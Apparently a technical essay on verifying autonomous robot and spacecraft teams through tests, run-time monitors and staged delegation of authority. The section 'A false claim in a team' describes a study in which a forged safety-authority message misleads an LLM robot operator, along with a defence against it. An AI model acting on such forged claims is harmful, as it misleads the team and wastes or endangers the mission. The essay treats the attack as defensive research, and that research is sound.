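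The last case matters because a robot can pass every safety test by doing almost nothing. In *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and colleagues (2023) rejected one driving program for testing because it braked to a stop whenever another car pulled up beside it. The survey rovers' tests should therefore include a minimum number of measurements as well as the limit on losses.

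Requirements can also conflict, so the tester needs to know which takes priority. About 21 minutes into the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the satellite stopped pointing within 30° of its target because it had turned to keep its sensor clear of the Sun. A tester who scored only the pointing would count this as a failure, but the network had correctly prioritized safety.

### How VIVAS finds misleading passes

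A test can also mislead when the situation it was meant to create never happens. Suppose a tester wants to see what the survey rovers do when all three need the relay at once. In the simulation, B drives slowly and arrives ten minutes late, so the three never compete for the relay. The run ends without a fault, but the team hasn't passed the test.

The European Space Agency (ESA) funded a framework called VIVAS that checks for this. It works in four steps:

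1. Engineers write a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings, and list the situations they want to test. For each one, they ask a model checker to prove that it can never happen. If it can, the checker returns a sequence of events that leads to it.
2. A program turns that sequence into exact settings for a detailed simulator. One sequence can produce many versions, for example with different times of day.
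3. The simulator runs the robot's actual software, including any learned parts.
4. A monitor checks whether the robot met its requirements and whether the intended situation really occurred.

Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) describes two trials on a simulated planetary rover. One dealt with activities of uncertain duration and power use, and the other with a program that looked for unusual objects in images. ESA lists VIVAS at technology readiness level 3, the proof-of-concept stage on a nine-level scale.

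Goyal and colleagues then applied VIVAS to a self-driving car in a simulator. The car drove in the middle lane of a motorway while two others moved around it. They chose 144 situations out of a possible 4,096 and ran each from three starting positions, which made 432 runs. Their results divide as follows:

| | No collision with a car ahead | Collision with a car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Intended situation occurred | 161 | 25 |
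| Intended situation did not occur | 197 | 49 |

A tester who looked only at collisions would count 358 passes, but 197 of those came from runs in which the car never faced the intended situation. Goyal and colleagues did not count those runs towards coverage. Only 81 of the 144 situations occurred in any run, leaving 63 untested.

Most of the situations were missing because the simplified model differed from the simulator. The model assumed that the self-driving car kept a constant speed, but its speed varied by up to 1 metre per second, so the other cars missed their intended positions. The other cars could also accelerate about twice as hard in the simulator as in the model. Engineers could correct such mismatches and run the missing cases again.

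The 49 collisions still need investigation, even though they happened in situations the tester had not intended. Even with complete coverage, the tests would have included only 144 situations, all selected by people and set in clear weather at noon.

### Cross-checking proofs, simulations and experiments

Proofs, simulations and physical tests rest on different assumptions, so engineers can use each to check the others. Farrell and colleagues describe this approach for a robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot should hand over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are right. Researchers combined formal verification, simulation and experiments on the real robot, and used the results of each to improve the models or requirements in the others.

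When test methods disagree, which one found the fault suggests where to look for the cause. If a model checker finds a collision between two survey rovers that never appears in simulation, the model may allow movements that real rovers can't make, or the simulations may have missed a rare order of events. Engineers can find out which by running the model checker's exact sequence in the simulator. If the rovers pass both checks but collide in a test yard, the model and the simulator probably share a false assumption, such as a stopping distance that is too short for loose sand.

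Farrell and colleagues also report on a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements, including where the gripper should touch the object and how much force it should use. They combined proofs with run-time monitors, which check a system while it runs, and tested the arm in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults that the researchers introduced on purpose. Some requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

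Researchers have mostly cross-checked narrow tasks such as these, and Farrell and colleagues list scaling up the approach as an open problem. A rover team has too many cases to repeat in every venue, but engineers can repeat a few. They could run the same failed formation drive in the simple simulator, on the networked processors and with real rovers, and compare how long the team takes to stop. If the rovers take 20 seconds and the simulator predicted five, the simulator's other results for formation driving need rechecking.

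## Checking decisions during the mission

Even a well-tested team will meet situations that its tests didn't cover, so each rover can carry a run-time monitor. This software compares a proposed action with current readings and blocks or stops any action that would break a stated limit. For example, CADRE's controllers block a drive when the battery is low.

### What the check replaces

In *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, Brat and Jonsson doubt that it is feasible to search through every plan a good planner might make.

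The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001, avoids that search. It pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simple, verified one. A decision module lets the advanced controller run until the system approaches the edge of its safe states, then hands control to the simple one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe, not do the advanced one's job. On a survey rover, it might only stop the rover or back it out along its own tracks.

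The approver then needs evidence that the check blocks every action that would break a limit, that its readings are accurate and recent, and that the fallback is safe wherever it may have to take over. This evidence doesn't depend on how the planner chooses its actions, so the developers can replace the planner without gathering it all again.

The check has to act before the rover reaches the limit. Suppose rover B must stay off slopes above 15° and its tilt sensor can be wrong by 1°. B drives at 3 centimetres per second, the monitor reads the sensor once a second, and the wheels take two seconds to stop. B can therefore travel 9 centimetres after its last acceptable reading. If the slope changes by at most 10° per metre, that adds 0.9°, and the monitor has to stop B at a reading of

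15 − 1 − 0.9 = 13.1°.

The 10° per metre is an assumption about the ground, so someone has to check it again if the planner sends B somewhere rougher.

A monitor is a program and can have its own errors. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying the monitors, the developers proved that their code matched its specification. They used randomized tests, not proof, to show that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory. This much work is feasible for a monitor but rarely for a planner.

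### Earth Observing One

NASA's Earth Observing One satellite used layers of such checks for more than a decade. Its Autonomous Sciencecraft software examined pictures on board and changed the satellite's schedule in response. If a picture of a volcano showed fresh lava, for example, the software could schedule more pictures without waiting for approval from the ground.

*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes satellite software in which each layer checked the one above. The planner scheduled activities over tens of minutes or longer. The executive turned each activity into commands and checked the satellite's state before and after sending them. The satellite's original flight software rejected dangerous commands from any source and could put the satellite into safe mode. All the new software's commands passed through one software bridge that operators could switch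 off.

Before the flight, specialists in each part of the satellite, such as power and navigation, studied the commands the new software could send and listed the ways they might cause harm. Chien puts the number at over 80. For each hazard, the team looked for a safeguard in every layer and built all those it could with reasonable effort. Two of the hazards show the pattern:

| Layer | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
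|---|---|---|
| Ground procedures | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" as a pair | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Times the instrument and switches it off if necessary | Refuses to start a turn if a cover is open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into safe mode |

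Chien counts the hardware as a fifth layer.

Layers of checks add much less protection if they share a mistake. Suppose each of five layers misses a dangerous command one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. But if 1% of dangerous commands break a limit that nobody put on the hazard list, every layer built from that list will miss those commands.

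Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004) explain in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* that a program generated some of the checks in the satellite's executive from the planner's model. This kept the two consistent, but it could also copy an error from the planner into the layer meant to catch it. In the paper's example, the text says that an instrument's cover must be open during calibration, but the planner's model and the generated check both require it to be closed. This mismatch may be only a slip in the paper.

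For testing, the team wrote a separate safety monitor without referring to either model. The monitor read the output commands and flagged any that broke a safety limit. The team could not test every case, because even with only two values each, 36 parameters give 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) cases, each lasting a few hours.

NASA planned a six-month trial of the software. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* records that the trial met its goals in May 2004, after 20 experiments in orbit, and that the software became the satellite's main system for mission planning and control that November. It remained the main system until the mission ended in 2017. JPL credited it with saving about $1 million a year in operating costs.

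### Four false alarms in orbit

Tran and colleagues describe four incidents in detail, and all were false alarms.

| Date | Cause | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | A timing bug made a successful step look like a failure | Cancelled the image analysis that depended on it |
| July 2004 | A check required the radio transmitter to show its "on" voltage before it could be switched on | Blocked a download, which operators then started by hand |
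| January 2005 | Operators switched the transmitter on for an unscheduled contact | Deleted the next scheduled contact |
| February 2005 | A busy processor delayed the reading that showed a cover had closed | Sent the "close" command again |

The layers worked as intended. In April, the planner had already committed to the next step when the failure report arrived, so the executive blocked that step and the planner removed a later one. In July, the executive also blocked the erasure of the stored pictures because the download had not finished.

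The July fault was not found in testing because the ground testbed had no transmitter. The testbed's simulated voltage stayed at the "on" value, so the faulty check always passed.

These incidents show the problems false alarms cause, but none is an example of a layer stopping a real danger. The satellite survived, and the software collected over 3,000 observations between the end of its trial and August 2005. That record supports the arrangement as a whole but doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

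### Actions that can't be undone

The Sciencecraft planner worked from a model that engineers had reviewed. A foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, can propose repairs that nobody wrote down beforehand, but it can also propose an action based on a wrong guess. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for using a foundation model as a planner without assuming that its proposals are correct.

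The main example is a power unit that has failed at an unoccupied lunar base. The inventory lists a spare module, but the spare is broken. Working modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

The method depends on whether the rover can undo an action:

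1. A program called the executor marks every relevant fact as true, false or undecided. Only trusted survey data and measurements can settle a fact. The inventory can't, and neither can anything the foundation model states.
2. The foundation model proposes a step.
3. If the step is reversible, the executor allows it unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. The rover may therefore go to collect a spare that might not be there, because a wrong guess costs only time.
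4. If the step is irreversible, the executor allows it only if every precondition is known to be true.
5. If any of those preconditions is undecided, the executor finds the cheapest set of measurements that would settle them in time. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds. A request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds and must start early enough for the reply to arrive before Earth sets.
6. If no such set exists, or Earth refuses, the rover stops and names the action it could not take.

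Huang and colleagues prove that the executor never runs an irreversible action whose precondition is false, regardless of what the planner proposes or how wrong the inventory is. The executor's facts are true at the start, and each measurement adds only true ones, so any fact it marks as known is true when it allows an action.

The proof assumes sound observations, meaning that any definite measurement result is correct. It also assumes that actions change only what their descriptions list, and that nothing changes between the last reading and the action.

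The researchers compared their rule with two others. They counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and at least one of its preconditions was false.

| Rule | Trials with a hazardous action, out of 21,000 with sound observations | Median time, relative to the fastest run of the same mission |
|---|---|---|
| Verify before every action | 0 | 1.50 |
| Assume unless known to be false | 7% | 1.13 |
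| Verify only before irreversible actions | 0 | 1.10 |

It was just as safe to verify everything, so the new rule's advantage is speed. The proof also predicts the zero, and the trials mainly confirm that the program follows the rule.

In 58 more detailed simulations with a real foundation model, the model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times in normal operation. The researchers inserted four more such proposals, and the executor blocked all 23. Under the "assume" rule, 21 such proposals went ahead, and eight of them were hazardous.

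The rover also completed 20 of 21 runs with unexpected faults. In one, a battery unit overheated after a repair because a shutter was closed, and Earth had already set below the horizon. The model had the rover open the shutter, wait three minutes and reset the unit. Two conventional systems with prewritten procedures or task models completed none of these missions. Engineers then revised both systems for six of the faults, taking no more than three hours per fault type. After that, one system completed four of the six missions and the other completed all six. The comparison therefore shows that the model is useful for faults nobody prepared for, but not that it is generally better than written procedures.

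The guarantee weakened slowly as sensors got worse. There were no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with observation error rates from 0.1% to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. In the detailed simulations, 0.72% of readings were wrong overall, but the error rate varied widely between types of reading. The reading that showed whether the gripper was holding something was wrong three times out of 64. The trials also generated each error independently, whereas glare or deep shadow could cause errors in several cameras at once.

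An approver should check the list of irreversible actions just as carefully. The researchers listed two: removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo at its destination. They classed ordinary picking and placing as reversible, but the rover dropped items in 10 of 196 attempts and had no way to pick them up from the ground. Five of the 58 runs ended with a dropped item. Driving on sand can also be irreversible, because a rover can get stuck, as Spirit did.

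This test used one simulated rover, not a team. The simulator also paused the mission clock while the model computed, which took a median of 12 minutes per run. In a team, another robot could change something between a rover's last reading and its action, which would break one of the proof's assumptions. A single supervisor can work out which situations are possible from its own observations and commands, without knowing how the planner works. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that this generally fails with several controllers, because what one can infer depends on what the others would do in circumstances it can't see.

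### A false claim in a team

Like an entry in the inventory, a message from another robot may be useful, but it isn't a measurement. In *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, Khalid and Min (2026) studied what happens when a team acts on a false message. They simulated 3 to 12 robots delivering goods in a warehouse, with a language model as the operator. A message that seemed to come from a safety authority reported obstacles that did not exist. Khalid and Min assumed that the operator believed it.

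Robots whose routes crossed the false obstacles had to go round them. Since all the robots shared a timetable of which robot would occupy each square, these detours forced changes on robots whose routes were clear. In some tests, the obstacles sealed off delivery points, so a team could not finish if it accepted the message.

Khalid and Min's remedy is to treat the claim as provisional. A second language model, which never receives the original message, gives each robot one of three jobs. Some robots inspect the claimed obstacles that lie on planned routes. Robots that might reach one before it is inspected detour temporarily, and the rest keep to their original routes. Ordinary software checks these assignments. The detours around a square can end as soon as any robot sees that it is clear.

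They measured success by the extra distance the team drove:

containment = 1 − (extra distance with the method / extra distance if the team believes the claim).

A score of 1 means no extra driving, and a negative score means the response added more driving than the false claim alone would have. The method scored between 0.60 and 1.00 in 11 of the 12 reported conditions. In the other condition, which had three robots whose routes were all blocked, it scored −0.65 because the team was too small to spare an inspector.

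Teams that inspected everything first did worse than teams that believed the message in all of these conditions. With 12 robots and a mixture of relevant and irrelevant obstacles, sending inspectors while the others halted scored −3.87, which means it caused nearly five times as much extra driving as believing the claim would have. The halts also delayed deliveries, which the score does not include.

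The score somewhat favours the new method because the score excludes inspections after the last delivery. More importantly, every claimed obstacle in the tests was false and every scan was correct. On the Moon, a report of soft sand may be true, and a rover that keeps to its route must be able to stop before reaching the sand. Khalid and Min leave partly true claims, limited communication and real robots to future work.

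### A shared record that accepts only verified changes

The warehouse team stopped the false claim from altering its trusted map. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, from June 2026, applies the same protection to the mission's whole state. The system keeps one record of the tasks and their dependencies, and another of the current situation, including each robot's commitments and battery charge and the shared resources in use. Once a proposed change passes the system's fixed tests, the software updates both records in a single step, so no robot can act on a half-finished change.

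Proposals that are acceptable separately can conflict with each other, so the software checks each one against a record that includes those it has already admitted. Suppose robots A and B both request the 3 p.m. relay slot while it is free. The software admits A's request and reserves the slot, then rejects B's request because the updated record shows that the slot is taken.

When something fails, the software replans only the tasks that depend on the failure and leaves the other robots' commitments unchanged. In a simulated factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks, the full system completed every task in each of five runs, with no invalid commitments. A version that replanned all unfinished work disturbed existing commitments about 42 times per run.

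Simulated construction sites were harder. Over 30 runs at each team size, the system completed 92% of tasks with 12 robots and 90% with 20, again without an invalid commitment. Without the tests, the 12-robot version averaged 27 invalid commitments per run. These counts cover only rules that the verifier itself enforces, so they show that it blocks invalid commitments but not that the robots would be physically safe.

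The tests took about one second of computing over a whole run with six robots. With 20 robots, they took about 150 seconds, which was nearly all of the system's decision time. The guarantee also depends on inputs that are up to date and err on the side of caution. If the record shows more charge than B has, the software can approve a drive that B can't finish. The simulations did not include poor radio links. A survey rover behind a crater rim could not read or change the record, so its role must define what it may do until contact returns.

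### How run-time checks fail

The filter on ispace's lander was a run-time check, but it rejected a correct reading because the lander's own estimate was wrong. A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Tran and colleagues suggest comparing a sensor that shows whether an instrument cover is open or closed with one that shows how far the cover has moved. Copies of the same monitor give less protection because they share its design errors. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where using different designs is the usual defence against such faults.

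Stopping can be dangerous too. Suppose B is in a shadowed crater, 90 metres from sunlight, and driving uses 1 watt-hour per metre. B needs 90 watt-hours to reach sunlight, so a monitor that halts it when its charge falls to 80 will strand it. With a margin of 30 watt-hours, the monitor should turn B round at 120, and this threshold has to rise as B drives further in. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe the general trade-off in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The advanced controller may operate only where engineers have shown that the backup can recover, so a weak or poorly understood backup leaves few conditions in which the advanced controller can be used.

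A series of safe actions can still make a mission fail. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most run-time checks look for immediate dangers such as collisions, not at whether a command leaves the mission achievable. B might take a safe detour and then have too little charge for its last two sites.

Separate monitors can also miss a danger that the robots create together. If a lander can supply 100 watts and each rover's monitor allows its rover to draw 60, two rovers can overload the lander while both monitors report no problem. The planner can prevent this by allotting each rover a share or by making rovers reserve power in a common record. Fallbacks must also be coordinated, because if dust makes all three rovers stop and call for help at once, they will jam the relay.

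Finally, a monitor can halt a mission too often. One that checks every second makes 36,000 checks in a ten-hour day. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, each rover stops three or four times a day, and the team about eleven times. Requiring three bad readings in a row would remove nearly all of these stops if the errors are independent, but it would not help with a sensor that is stuck on a wrong value. It would also add two seconds to B's reaction time, so the monitor would have to act at 12.5° instead of 13.1° and would rule out more ground.

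Some monitors cause a rover to stop and start repeatedly when a reading hovers near the limit. Setting the threshold for continuing lower than the threshold for stopping prevents this. For example, B could stop at 13° and continue only below 11°.

Operators will want to loosen a check that keeps stopping a healthy rover. Earth Observing One's team had good reason to remove two faulty rules that had disrupted ground contacts. But an approver may have accepted an unverified planner only because a particular check was in place, so removing that check needs as much evidence as approving the planner did.

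## Extending robots' authority in stages

Letting a robot make a new decision takes as much evidence as removing a check on it. Mission teams have usually gathered that evidence by handing over one decision at a time, starting with those that could do the least harm. For example, Earth Observing One's software ran the satellite as an experiment before NASA made it the main control system.

### Why Mars operators are cautious

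NASA's Spirit rover had worked on Mars for more than five years when it broke through a thin crust into soft sand in spring 2009. One of its six wheels had already failed. Engineers rehearsed escapes with a test rover on Earth and spent months trying them on Mars, but in January 2010 NASA gave up and declared it a stationary research station. Spirit could no longer drive to a slope that would tilt its solar panels towards the winter Sun. It last contacted Earth that March.

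Spirit's loss shows that one bad drive can lead to the loss of a rover, so operators have preferred to begin by giving rovers decisions where a mistake wastes only an observation. The loss does not show that a rover would choose worse than a human, because people on Earth planned Spirit's drives.

### Choosing rocks to study

The first such decision was which rock to look at. After a drive, a rover is in a place that nobody on Earth has seen yet, so its narrow-view instruments must wait for the next commands or take measurements blindly. JPL's AEGIS software lets the rover choose a target itself. It finds rocks in a picture from the rover's navigation camera, ranks them by criteria scientists have set, such as size and brightness, and points an instrument at the best one.

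*AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover* (Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that JPL uploaded AEGIS to the Opportunity rover in December 2009. There it aimed only a camera. Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016 to aim a laser that vaporises tiny spots of rock. JPL reports that in the first year more than 93% of AEGIS's targets were of the material the scientists preferred, compared with about 24% expected from blind pointing. The average number of laser shots per Martian day rose by 22%, from 255 to 311.

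The laser made mistakes more serious. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*, by Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024), explains that on the next rover, Perseverance, the laser could damage the rover's own hardware, and pointing too close to the Sun could damage the instrument. The team reused some test evidence from Curiosity but ran new tests in software and on a nearly complete copy of Perseverance. It then tested AEGIS on Mars from March to May 2022. The first release, in late May, used standard settings that operators could not adjust until February 2023.

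AEGIS rejects any target that would require pointing the instrument dangerously close to the Sun or at the rover, and the rover's flight software checks every command again. AEGIS also drops a target if the wheels or arm have moved since it was chosen, because the earlier safety check no longer applies.

By May 2026, AEGIS had selected 293 targets on Perseverance without once triggering the flight software's protections. If each target counts as an independent trial, this supports a claim that AEGIS sends an unsafe command less than about 1% of the time. That would be weak evidence if AEGIS were the only safeguard. JPL could accept it because the flight software would block an unsafe command, and the rover would lose one measurement.

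One failure came from the combination of two delegated decisions. Perseverance had chosen its own path and stopped on a slope with its camera pointing west and tilted upward. The Sun was in the picture, and AEGIS found no usable target. The driving software and AEGIS had both worked within their rules. On later drives, the operators pointed the camera away from the west. Anyone who approves a second delegated decision should test it together with the first.

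### Driving without review

Perseverance's navigation software chooses a path between the points that human drivers set. The rover's longest drive without human review covered 699.9 metres, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*. In December 2025, JPL said the rover had relied on autonomous driving for more than 90% of its whole journey.

That share reflects how much the mission team trusts the software and doesn't measure its safety. The drivers choose where to use the software, and they can mark ground that the rover must not enter. They still need that control because cameras measure the shape of the ground better than its strength, and the crust under Spirit had looked firm. When an AI model chose the waypoints for two drives in December 2025, engineers reviewed its routes before sending them to the rover.

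### Letting Perseverance change its schedule

Perseverance's onboard planner can decide when the rover works, sleeps and heats its equipment, but scientists still decide what work the rover does. Under the old system, the rover wasted any time left over from an activity.

Before the planner controlled the real rover, engineers tested its 56,000 lines of code on scenarios drawn from roughly a year of Perseverance's operations, according to Chien. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how engineers adapted real plans from between the 100th and 600th Martian days of the mission and ran them with the planner in control. The first release had to meet 154 requirements, which engineers covered with 32 groups of tests.

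In some tests, engineers forced activities to fail. In one, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. D could run once C had either finished or been removed from the schedule. When the engineers made A fail, the planner removed C but still ran D. If D had required C to succeed, one failure could have prevented the rover from doing the rest of the day's work.

The campaign found 57 anomalies, and several of the most serious involved heating control. Engineers corrected some in the code and handled others with new operating rules, such as a flight rule for the people writing plans. Such a rule becomes part of the evidence. If a later team forgets it, the planner may be given a case that its developers knew it could not handle.

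The planner then took control in steps, which Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, calls "crawl, walk, run".

| Stage | What the planner could do |
|---|---|
| First trial on Mars | Start, delay and abort dummy activities for about 30 minutes |
| Second trial | Also control sleep, heating and radio windows, still with dummy activities |
| Third trial | Run real science and engineering work for one Martian day |
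| First release, October 2023 | Move activities earlier or later but keep their order |
| Second release | Reorder activities, extend drives and add optional observations |

Most of the earlier evidence came from simulation, so the team also used the trials to check whether the real rover behaved the same way. It did, which justified relying on simulated cases that nobody would try on Mars.

People also needed preparation. More than 150 staff attended training, and in August 2023 the team rehearsed a full planning cycle with the test rover, using the results of one simulated day to plan the next. For the first six months or so, a specialist in the planner sat with the operations team.

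The planner can expand activities to fill spare time and weigh preferred start times, but the team left these features off in Mars operations. Their value did not justify the effort of verifying them and preparing operators to use them. An approver can apply the same test to a survey rover. If letting B choose its waiting time saves ten minutes a day but takes a month to check, the planner should keep making that decision.

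By the end of January 2025, 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports were connected with the new system. Only six of the 25 involved failed activities, and none made the team stop using the planner. The rover returned to the old system only when the Sun blocked communication with Earth and during a flight-software update. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports totals of more than 700 Martian days and 12,000 activities through December 2025, with the schedule changing about 16 times a day.

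These are strong results for one rover with a large operations team, but they provide little evidence about conflicts between rovers, which cannot arise with a single vehicle.

### Starling's joint decisions

NASA's four small Starling satellites, launched in July 2023, provided the first evidence from orbit about a team that makes decisions without a leader. *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment called Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy, in which the satellites studied the upper atmosphere by measuring how it affects GPS signals.

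Each satellite could observe only a limited number of GPS signals, so the team had to divide them. Each satellite estimated which signals would be most informative, shared its estimates by radio, and then computed an allocation for the whole team. The satellites could spread out to search for interesting features or observe one feature together from several angles.

The designers ensured that a bad choice would do almost no harm. Each satellite recorded all its GPS data, including the signals it had not selected, and sent the full set to the ground. Analysts could therefore compare the team's choices with the best possible ones without losing any data. Operators also ran command sequences on a ground simulator with real hardware before sending them.

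Only three of the four satellites took part, because a hardware fault limited radio uploads to the fourth and it never received the necessary software. The others could not pass the software on because files larger than about 50 kilobytes did not transfer reliably between satellites.

The goal was for the satellites to return to a common plan within five minutes of a disagreement. In one period that Miller and colleagues analysed, they took 2.04 seconds on average and 46 seconds at most. But the three satellites had the same plan in only 893 of 2,709 one-second cycles, about a third of the time. New measurements kept changing the best allocation, and agreement often lasted only a few seconds.

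That was good enough for selecting GPS signals, where a disagreement might lead two satellites to measure the same thing, but it would not be good enough for rovers choosing where to drive. Two rovers heading for the same site at 3 centimetres per second could each travel 1.4 metres during a 46-second disagreement.

NASA kept more control over the satellites' orbits. Another experiment let the onboard software plan manoeuvres, but people on the ground had to check each plan for possible collisions and approve it before the satellites could fly it. The first plan required a total change in speed of 4.56 metres per second, when the limit was 0.6. Engineers traced part of the trouble to an error in the software's estimate of its orbit and switched to a different source of position data. The plans then met every limit, but a rehearsal with the software disconnected from the satellite's controls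 showed that the software issued commands at the wrong times. The satellites flew none of the manoeuvres during the main mission.

The speed limit and rehearsal gates exposed bad plans and bad execution of acceptable plans, respectively. An approver who had stopped testing at the first good plan would have missed the timing fault.

After the main mission, NASA extended the satellites' authority by one step. NASA (2025) reports that in summer 2025, a satellite that detected a change in the atmosphere could switch on its own radio, tell the others and agree with them on a plan to observe it. An unnecessary transmission wastes power only until the satellite switches its radio off, whereas a mistaken manoeuvre uses propellant that the satellite cannot recover.

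### CADRE is still waiting to fly

CADRE will give a team of robots authority over movement on the Moon. In September 2026, Wanjiku Chebet Kanjumba's article in Popular Science still gave late 2026 as the launch date. In November, the chief executive of Intuitive Machines gave a target of March or April 2027 and said the company had completed integrated engine testing, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook*.

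The rovers will have about two weeks to work on the Moon, which is too short to repeat Perseverance's gradual rollout over months. Operators could still have the rovers explore separate areas before trying a formation drive, since one rover can stop exploring without stopping the others.

### A competition and a weapons policy

From 2018 to 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge, which tested how far one person could supervise a robot team. The courses included mine tunnels and an unfinished nuclear power station. The final course, in a former limestone mine, had tunnel, urban and cave sections. Each team's supervisor could see the robots' data and send commands, but radio contact often failed underground, so the robots had to explore without supervision and report when they returned to range.

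DARPA required an emergency stop on the robots and judged teams mainly by how many hidden objects they found and located to within 5 metres. In the 2021 final, the winning team, CERBERUS, and the runner-up each scored 23 out of 40. This was good evidence that mixed teams could work on a course they had not seen, but not that they would meet a limit on losses, because a team could lose robots and still win. The owner of the survey rovers would need to count every robot that failed to return, and to run many more missions than a competition allows.

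US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons, including systems that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 text calls for rigorous verification and validation, and for realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the system must go through testing again.

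The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so the officials have to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. A developer should confirm which version is in force before designing a test programme around it. The directive's most useful feature for robot teams generally is that approval does not carry over automatically to a changed system.

### Missions that get only one attempt

Staged approval is too slow for some missions. Ono and colleagues point out that NASA built its knowledge of Mars over 22 missions, each of which could build on earlier ones. Spacecraft take about ten years to reach Saturn's moons, so repeating the Mars approach there would take centuries.

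The objection is strong against stages that each need a new spacecraft, but weaker against stages within one mission. All of Perseverance's trials with its planner took place on the same rover, after landing. Ono and colleagues themselves propose that a spacecraft at an unexplored world begin with simple, low-risk work, such as taking pictures from orbit, and attempt driving or drilling once it knows more about the place. This resembles extending authority in stages, except that the robot may have to judge for itself when it has enough evidence to continue. The mission team would need to set the conditions for continuing before launch, or have the robot wait for an answer from Earth where the situation allows.

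Even a mission with a generous schedule can run short of time. One goal for Perseverance's planner was to begin work within 90 days of landing, but it began after 959 days. Starling's main mission lasted ten months and ended before the manoeuvre software was ready.

A flyby mission offers the least opportunity to extend the software's authority in stages because the important events may last only hours. Operators can rehearse pointing and timing during the cruise, but not an encounter with an unknown moon. They could instead put the essential observations in a fixed sequence and let the software choose only among optional ones, so that poor choices would not prevent the mission from collecting its main data.

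That compromise fails when the essential task requires local decisions, as in an ocean beneath ice. The approver must then rely on simulations, hardware tests and experience from other missions. Some evidence from one mission can apply to another, as with AEGIS, though its team retested AEGIS for each new rover. These sources don't fully replace the evidence that a one-shot mission lacks, so the owner has to accept more uncertainty about the risk or choose a less ambitious task.

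### Re-approval after a change

New software or a move to a new location can invalidate the evidence that justified a robot team's authority on a mission. The approver should keep a list of the assumptions behind each delegated decision, so that after a change they can tell which evidence still applies.

| Change | What may still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Tests of unchanged hardware and of separate monitors | The changed part, and everything that shares its data, timing or processor |
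| Role | Basic driving and sensor tests | New limits, new combinations of tasks, and the response when the robot refuses |
| Site | Proofs about the code | Sensor accuracy, wheel slip, power use, radio coverage and every margin based on the old ground |
| Team size | Limits that each robot can check alone | Shared resources, collisions, changes of leader and the division of risk |

When a new release of Perseverance's flight software arrived, engineers repeated a large subset of the earlier tests and looked for differences, a practice Parjan and Gaines describe that is a useful minimum for software updates. A team whose robots update one another, as Starling's satellites later did, needs an extra test because its robots may have different versions during the update. With three rovers, each on either the old or the new version, there are 2³ = 8 combinations. The simplest rule is to suspend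 joint tasks until all three report the same version.

A new site can require new thresholds even when the software stays the same. Rover B's monitor stops it at a measured slope of 13.1°, a threshold that assumes the slope changes by at most 10° per metre. On ground where the slope can change by 20° per metre, B could gain 0.9° more than the threshold allows for before stopping, so the threshold has to fall to 12.2°.

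Adding a fourth survey rover affects the other three. When the team had three rovers, its 3% limit on losses allowed 1% for each. Split equally among four, the same limit allows only 0.75% each, so even the unchanged rovers need new plans or better evidence. The number of pairs that could collide also doubles, from three to six. Tech Briefs reports that the team behind Starling's joint decisions also studied larger swarms in a simulated lunar orbit. Such simulations can reveal problems of scale cheaply, but tests on the three satellites in orbit cannot confirm the results for larger swarms.

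Losing a rover also changes the team's size. The original limit was on the chance of losing *any* rover, and that has now happened. The owner must set a new limit for the remaining rovers before the planner assigns them the lost rover's area.

With the affected evidence identified, the approver can restore authority in this order:

1. Repeat the affected tests, cheapest first, and include every failure that earlier tests found.
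2. Let the new software make decisions without carrying them out. Compare them with what the old software or the operators did.
3. Allow decisions that the robot can reverse, in a small area and for a fixed period.
4. Extend the area, the period or the range of decisions, but only one of these at a time.
5. Record the new assumptions, the people who accepted the evidence and the events that will end the approval.

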